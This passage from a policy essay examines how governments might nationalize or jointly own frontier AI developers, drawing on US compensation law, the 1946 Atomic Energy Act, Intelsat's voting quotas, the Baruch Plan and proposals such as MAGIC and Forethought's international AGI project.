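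Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. Ackerman's proposal to pay nothing would therefore fail unless the companies were worthless. The owners probably could not stop the transfer itself, because they could sue for the money afterward.

For a listed company, a court would probably start with the share price and multiply it by the number of shares. It would then have to deal with several complications:

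- **The date.** Compensation usually depends on the value when the government takes the property, but courts try to exclude changes in value that the government's own plan caused. They might use the price from before nationalization became likely. That date is hard to choose when politicians have discussed public stakes for months.
- **Control.** Share prices reflect small holdings, and the buyer of a whole company usually pays more. The law compensates owners for what they lose, not for what the government gains, so ordinary stockholders might not get this premium.
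- **Shares with no market price.** Anthropic's founders would want payment for the single share that gives them 50.1% of the general vote. The trust's share has no claim on profits, so a court might award almost nothing for the right to elect most of the board.
- **The business itself.** When the government takes land, it usually owes nothing for lost customers. It does if it takes over the business, as the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), about a laundry that the army had used during the war.

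OpenAI is harder to value because its shares do not trade on an exchange. The obvious starting point is the price in its last funding round, but investors in such rounds often get protections that other shareholders lack, so applying their price to every share can overstate the company's value. The government and the owners could argue over the price for years. After the government moved the bankrupt Penn Central railroad's lines into Conrail, a new company, in 1976, the two sides took more than four years to settle on a price of about $2.1 billion.

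Compensation for nationalized companies varies abroad, but a government cannot always choose its own formula. Ackerman acknowledges learning only after the first column that France paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. In January 1982 France's Constitutional Council accepted the nationalizations but found the proposed compensation inadequate, and the government had to raise it.

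| | Amount | Share of one year's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its listing on November 19, 2026 | About $2 trillion | 38% |
| OpenAI, at its March 2026 funding round | $852 billion | 16% |
| Both | About $2.85 trillion | 55% |
| Both, with a 30% premium for control | About $3.7 trillion | 71% |
| Federal revenue, fiscal year 2025 | About $5.2 trillion | 100% |

The government already spends more than it collects, so it would have to borrow nearly all of this. At 4.5%, interest on $2.85 trillion would be about $128 billion a year, and neither company earns a profit that could help pay it. Waiting has also raised the price. In June 2026 the two companies were worth about $1.8 trillion together, and that month the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* predicted that each would list at over $1 trillion. Anthropic alone listed at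 about twice that, though the price could fall just as quickly.

About $190 billion of the money would go to the OpenAI Foundation, which would become a very rich charity with no control over OpenAI, much as OpenAI had proposed in December 2024.

### What the money would not buy

Even if the government bought every share of a developer, the employees could still quit. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI own stock, so the purchase would make them rich and give them less financial reason to stay. The government could offer large retention bonuses, but people who object to working for the military might still leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and rival developers would be eager to hire them.

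On top of the purchase price, the government would inherit Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, mostly for other firms' computers. Such contracts sometimes let a supplier withdraw if the customer's ownership changes. The government could take the leases or the data centers too, but it would have to pay for them and would then be nationalizing part of Amazon's or Google's business.

American law cannot directly transfer property in other countries. A government can reduce this problem by taking the parent company's shares rather than its assets. Spain did this to the Rumasa business group in 1983, and three years later Britain's highest court let one of the nationalized companies sue in England for its sherry trademarks. Even so, a foreign government could restrict a data center on its territory, and foreign customers could leave. Google DeepMind would be especially hard for the US government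 to take over because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

### The atomic energy monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the nearest American precedent for nationalizing a whole technology. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. On January 1, 1947, the commission took over the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime atomic bomb program, including its laboratories, plants and stock of nuclear material.

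The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a very broad monopoly. Only the government could own enriched uranium, plutonium or, except for small research facilities, the plants that made them. Private companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a license to sell it. The act barred patents on bombs and on methods of making their material, and required compensation for patents it canceled. It also made information about weapons, nuclear material and nuclear power secret from the moment anyone discovered it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. The maximum penalty for betraying these secrets was death.

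Contractors ran most of this for the commission, which inherited about 4,000 government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. The government owned the plants and paid their costs, while General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Union Carbide operated the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The scientists and engineers were therefore outside the federal pay scale. OODA Loop describes a proposal to organize AI this way, with public infrastructure and private operators. This arrangement would ease the staffing problem, but the government would have to trust contractors who knew more than it did.

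The rules made independent private research on reactors almost impossible, because a company could not own the fuel, see most of the technical information or build a commercial reactor. Only firms with government contracts gained much experience, which probably helped General Electric and Westinghouse dominate the civilian reactor market later. The government did help researchers by supplying radioactive isotopes to hospitals and universities and paying for a great deal of basic science.

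### Why Congress loosened the monopoly

By 1954 the case for complete secrecy was much weaker. The Soviet Union and Britain both had atomic bombs and were building reactors to generate electricity. President Eisenhower wanted to offer civilian nuclear technology to friendly countries, and Congress hoped private companies would pay for its development at home.

| | 1946 act | 1954 act | 1964 act |
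|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Government only | Government only | Government only |
| Power reactors | Government only | Private companies may own them under license | No change |
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Government only | Government owns the material and leases it to license holders | Private ownership allowed, and required for power companies by mid-1973 |

The 1964 change came after utilities began ordering reactors on ordinary commercial terms. The government no longer wanted to finance and own the fuel for a growing private industry.

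OODA Loop treats the commission as a warning against nationalization. The monopoly did delay private research, but it was probably not the main reason nuclear power developed slowly in the United States. Companies remained reluctant after 1954, partly because they could not get enough insurance, and in 1957 Congress had to limit their liability for accidents. Britain's state-owned program opened a large power station in 1956, about a year before the first one opened in the United States.

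### Uranium and models

The comparison with AI is strongest for physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips. A government that controlled the chips could prevent most rival training runs without owning any developer. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow something close to this, but notes that experts dispute whether it could work without Congress or the courts.

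In 1946 the government already owned almost everything it put under the Atomic Energy Commission. The Manhattan Project had cost taxpayers about $2 billion, less than $50 billion in today's money. The government had no shareholders to compensate and hardly any private industry to close. AI developers have private owners and millions of customers, and companies in many other industries have built products on their models. A government monopoly on AI as broad as the 1946 monopoly on atomic energy would disrupt all of them.

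Models are also much easier to copy than uranium is to enrich, and an American monopoly would not bind Chinese developers such as ByteDance. Secrecy rules like those of 1946 would cover professors and hobbyists who discovered a better training method on their own, which would raise serious free-speech questions. In 1979, the government used its nuclear secrecy rules to persuade a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

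The nuclear record only partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument about spying. Government security might still be much better than a startup's, but it did not keep the bomb's design secret for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed designs to the Soviet Union while the army ran the project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than many American officials had expected.

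That test led to the commission's most important dispute about safety. In October 1949 its scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, as did three of the five commissioners. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950. The monopoly had removed all domestic competition, but fear of a foreign rival was enough to push the program ahead. A national AI project would face the same pressure from China, and its expert board could resist a president only if Congress had made the board's refusal binding.

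## International ownership: Intelsat, the Baruch Plan and proposals for a joint AI project

A government that nationalized its own AI developers would still have foreign rivals. Some writers therefore want several governments to own or direct AI development together, so that the members have less reason to race each other. Nobody has created such a body for AI. The best precedent is Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned a system of communications satellites from 1964 until 2001. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946, was far more ambitious, but the Soviet Union would not accept it.

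### Four designs

The most sweeping design is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member governments would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing, and would order cloud-computing companies to stop any training run above the limit. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, which the public was already using when the consortium was proposed, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times that limit.

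The consortium would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. Its researchers would work at a guarded site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Any country could join and share the benefits, but only selected people could do the most sensitive research. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. Whether it would do so depends on who votes, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose voting rules or a budget. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

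Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, proposes a more detailed plan for a project led by the United States in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found it. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, and large companies could join later. Members would buy shares and receive part of the profits. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times higher than the consortium's.

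The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than take them over, and would own the models they built. Half of its data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

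Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project and increase investment gradually, depending on the results. Later it would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield would combine the partnership with an international inspection agency and a rule that only countries with certified AI regulation may import advanced chips. Access to chips would then be a strong reason to join. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take decades.

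An AI research center modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would affect existing developers least. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on the council and pays according to its national income. CERN may not do military work and must make its results public. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for large AI data centers to a CERN for AI. A center like CERN could give university researchers computers they cannot afford, but companies could carry on as before. A duty to publish would suit safety research much better than research on dangerous models.

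Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an example of keeping control of a technology by concentrating it in one place. CERN can do this because no company wants to build a rival collider, but several companies are already building frontier models. Those companies also spend far more than CERN, whose annual budget is less than $2 billion. Anthropic alone has committed more than 400 times that amount to purchases and leases.

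| Design | Members | Votes | Funding | Existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states, perhaps led by the US and China | Not specified | Member states | May not train advanced models; may continue with narrow ones |
| Forethought's plan | Nine founders; others can buy shares | In proportion to shares; 52% for the US | Shares sold to governments and companies | One or more work for the project under contract |
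| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Led by the US | Public and private money, growing after a pilot | Partners at first; remaining projects join later |
| CERN model | States that sign its convention | One per state | Contributions based on national income | Unaffected |

### How Intelsat's members voted

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the general public held the rest. In August 1964 a group of mostly Western governments agreed to own the satellites jointly and made Comsat the manager.

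The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists a quota for each member, a percentage that fixed its share of the costs and of the satellites, and its number of votes. The quotas depended on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The members expected to spend $200 million, so the United States, with a quota of 61%, owed $122 million and had 61 votes. Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American quota as 60.1%, but the nineteen quotas add up to 100% only if it was 61%.

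The governing committee had to try for unanimity, and it usually succeeded. If it failed, it could settle ordinary matters by a simple majority, so the United States could win any such vote as long as enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, were harder. They needed

*Y* ≥ *L* + 12.5,

where *Y* is the number of votes in favor and *L* is the number held by the largest member. At first *L* was 61, so a budget needed 73.5 votes. If the committee had not approved it after 60 days, the margin could fall from 12.5 to 8.5, and 69.5 votes were then enough. The same exception applied to contracts, launches and the choice of satellite for the first worldwide system.

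| Members in favor | Votes | Enough at first? | Enough after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | No | No |

The European members could therefore delay a budget for two months if they all opposed it, but they could not stop it if the other three members sided with the United States. Britain's quota was just too small for it and the United States to decide by themselves. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the total, and the existing members' quotas shrank in proportion. The American quota could fall no lower than about 50.6% (61% × 0.83), so the United States was sure to keep a majority.

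Forethought's plan for AI copies much of this. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10%, and later buyers could take the remaining 23%. The United States could decide most matters alone, but important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include which developer to hire, what principles the AI must follow and when to release a model.

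The requirement for six founders is essential because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. Only the requirement for other founders' consent would then prevent it from deciding everything, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement.

American leadership would also be expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 52% share of that would cost the United States $520 billion, about a tenth of one year's federal revenue.

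### Why states joined Intelsat

The United States was far enough ahead in satellites to build a system alone, but it wanted partners, largely because of the Cold War. Officials hoped a worldwide system would win over developing countries, and a purely American one would have been less effective propaganda. They also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. Some cooperation was unavoidable anyway, since other countries had to permit ground stations and help reserve radio frequencies.

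European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. Joining gave them votes, part of the revenue and free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts. When bids were equally good, Intelsat tried to divide contracts among the members' companies roughly in line with their quotas. Membership carried little risk, because a country could leave with three months' notice.

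The agreement came two years after the 1962 law. The United States kept the talks short by negotiating with a small group of allies and leaving out the United Nations. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Forethought considers Intelsat proof that several countries can build an important commercial technology together. I think it is good evidence that such a project can start quickly, but joining Intelsat required much less of its members than joining an AI project would. In 1964 there was no commercial satellite business to take over, and no company had to give up a product that customers were already using. American allies may have more to bargain with now, since making AI chips depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. Forethought points out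 that this could get the allies better terms but also prolong the negotiations.

### The renegotiation and the end of public ownership

The United States had promised to renegotiate later so that it could get a quick agreement on favorable terms. The second round of talks opened in February 1969, and Intelsat's members hoped to have new terms in force by January 1970, but they missed that date by three years. The old terms applied in the meantime, so the United States had little reason to hurry.

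The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the new terms, which took effect on February 12, 1973. A member's share now depended on how much it used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. If the governors could not agree unanimously, an important proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to join it to be sure of blocking a proposal. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

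The European governments had expected their position to improve over time as they caught up in satellite technology. America's partners in an AI project could not count on their position improving. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its first set of terms within five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might have half the project's computers on its territory and AI that could do most of the work its allies had contributed. The allies would therefore be wise to insist on the shutdown switches and the divided weights from the beginning.

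Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite services until the late 1980s. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how new satellite companies then complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Cables also took some of Intelsat's business, and its own leaders found that decisions among governments took too long. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company.

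Congress passed a law the following year that tied Intelsat's American licenses to privatization. On July 18, 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in that company. Three years later the company's board approved a sale to four private investors. The United States could not have dissolved Intelsat alone, but it had great influence over the outcome because it controlled access to the American market.

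### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations created its Atomic Energy Commission, whose members were the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. On June 14 the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, asked it to set up an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest.

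Baruch took the idea of international ownership from an American committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. The committee doubted that inspectors could detect cheating if every country ran its own plants, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. If the international authority alone could run dangerous plants, finding one run by a country would prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

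Baruch added penalties to this design. A country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect themselves or their allies. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working. Acheson thought the penalties were a mistake, because no voting rule could make a great power accept punishment without a war.

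Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union objected that Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs while everyone else opened their mines and factories to foreigners. It also expected a majority friendly to the United States to run the authority and interfere in the Soviet economy, and it refused to give up the veto. The objections were reasonable, but Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any plan that stopped him.

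On December 30, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's approach. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority could not put the plan into effect without the Soviet Union, which in June 1948 vetoed a Security Council resolution supporting a later version. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

### What an AI body would have in common with it

An AI body would face the same dispute over who gives up what first, and China's leaders would probably see the offer in Forethought's plan much as Stalin saw Baruch's. China would have to stop training frontier models while an American-led project trained larger ones. In return, it could buy access to some of the project's models, and the members would promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. It would also receive part of the 10% of shares set aside for cooperative countries. Half of those shares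 are split equally among the countries and half by population, so China would get roughly 1% of the project. It could buy more shares, but it would still have far fewer votes than the United States.

There is also no good answer yet to Acheson's point about punishment. Forethought prefers a small coalition to a UN project partly because the Security Council could block a UN project's decisions. A coalition could act without China's consent, but its main penalty would be to exclude China from trade in AI. Exclusion would hurt a country that relied on imported chips and models much more than one that made its own.

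AI inspectors would have an easier job than nuclear inspectors in some respects. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each sensitive nuclear item, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. A large training run would also be difficult to hide. Belfield expects the largest one in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a million people use.

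But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in five years. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the legal limit over time to match, but inspectors would then have to watch many more data centers, and eventually perhaps ordinary businesses. Someone who stole a copy of a finished model would also not need to do any training.

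### Congress, owners and export rules

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all of them do. Presidents have often avoided this requirement by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities, which is how the United States joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1945. The country joined Intelsat by executive agreement, without a treaty vote in the Senate, relying on the 1962 satellite law for authority. A similar law could authorize an AI project.

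The president could hardly take the United States into a joint AI project without Congress. Only Congress could provide hundreds of billions of dollars, and the ban on private training runs would almost certainly need a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an international obligation does not automatically become law that American courts enforce. Leaving the project would be much easier than joining it. In January 2026, without a vote in Congress, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations.

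Governments also cannot contribute companies they do not own. They would have to pay the owners the full price, as in any nationalization, or persuade them to sell. A sale of OpenAI would also require its foundation's approval. Forethought's contracts would avoid the purchase, but a developer that did not win a contract would have to give up its main business and would probably sue for compensation. The winner would have a strong bargaining position, since very few companies can do this work and its researchers could refuse to move to another developer.

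The project would then need permission to share its technology among its members. An order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 could immediately exclude British and Japanese engineers from a joint project. Intelsat had a milder version of this problem. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programs.

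Forethought's safeguards would add to the difficulty, because sending parts of the weights to eight foreign governments and building half the data centers abroad would mean exporting models and chips on a huge scale. The Commerce Department could issue one broad license for this, but could also suspend that license in a dispute. The other founders should therefore ask for an exemption in the statute that authorizes the project. They would also need comparable promises from one another, since countries such as Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

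### Who could sue the project

Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, an international organization that the president designates has the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government. The Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in Washington over the plant's pollution.

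The corporation argued that its immunity was nearly absolute, as a foreign government's had been in 1945. The court held, by seven votes to one, that an international organization has only the immunity that foreign governments have now, which does not cover many claims about commercial activity in the United States. The plaintiffs still lost, because a lower court later found that their case was mainly about what happened in India.

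An AI project that trained models in American data centers and sold access to them would be much easier to sue. The members could write broader immunity into the treaty, and they would have good reason to, because courts in one country could otherwise order the project to reveal secrets or to pay damages that every member would have to fund. But with full immunity, someone harmed by the world's only frontier developer could not take it to court.

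Intelsat's founding agreement did not mention immunity, according to *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials*, a set of papers from 1968 and 1969. The privileges it later received helped turn its competitors against it. Its members agreed to take legal disputes with one another to an independent tribunal, but this did not help outsiders. A treaty for an AI project could offer outsiders more by waiving immunity for claims of physical injury or property damage and protecting only the secrecy of the models. Even then, only the member governments could enforce the limits on what the project built, through their votes, the tribunal and the shutdown switches.

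### The UN and British initiatives of 2026

The official proposals of late 2026 are much more modest. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and, according to the Prime Minister's Office, will use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

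Both initiatives seek oversight of AI, but neither would create a joint project or give an international body shares in a developer, seats on its board or a veto over its models. The Secretary-General cannot impose a framework on member states, and G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each government would have to pass and enforce its own laws.

An agreement on inspections could nevertheless make a joint project more feasible later. Belfield's inspection agency would need governments to report what their developers are doing and to let outsiders check it, and the British proposal covers both. Guterres's one-year deadline is very ambitious, however. Intelsat's first agreement took twice as long and did not need the consent of any US rival.
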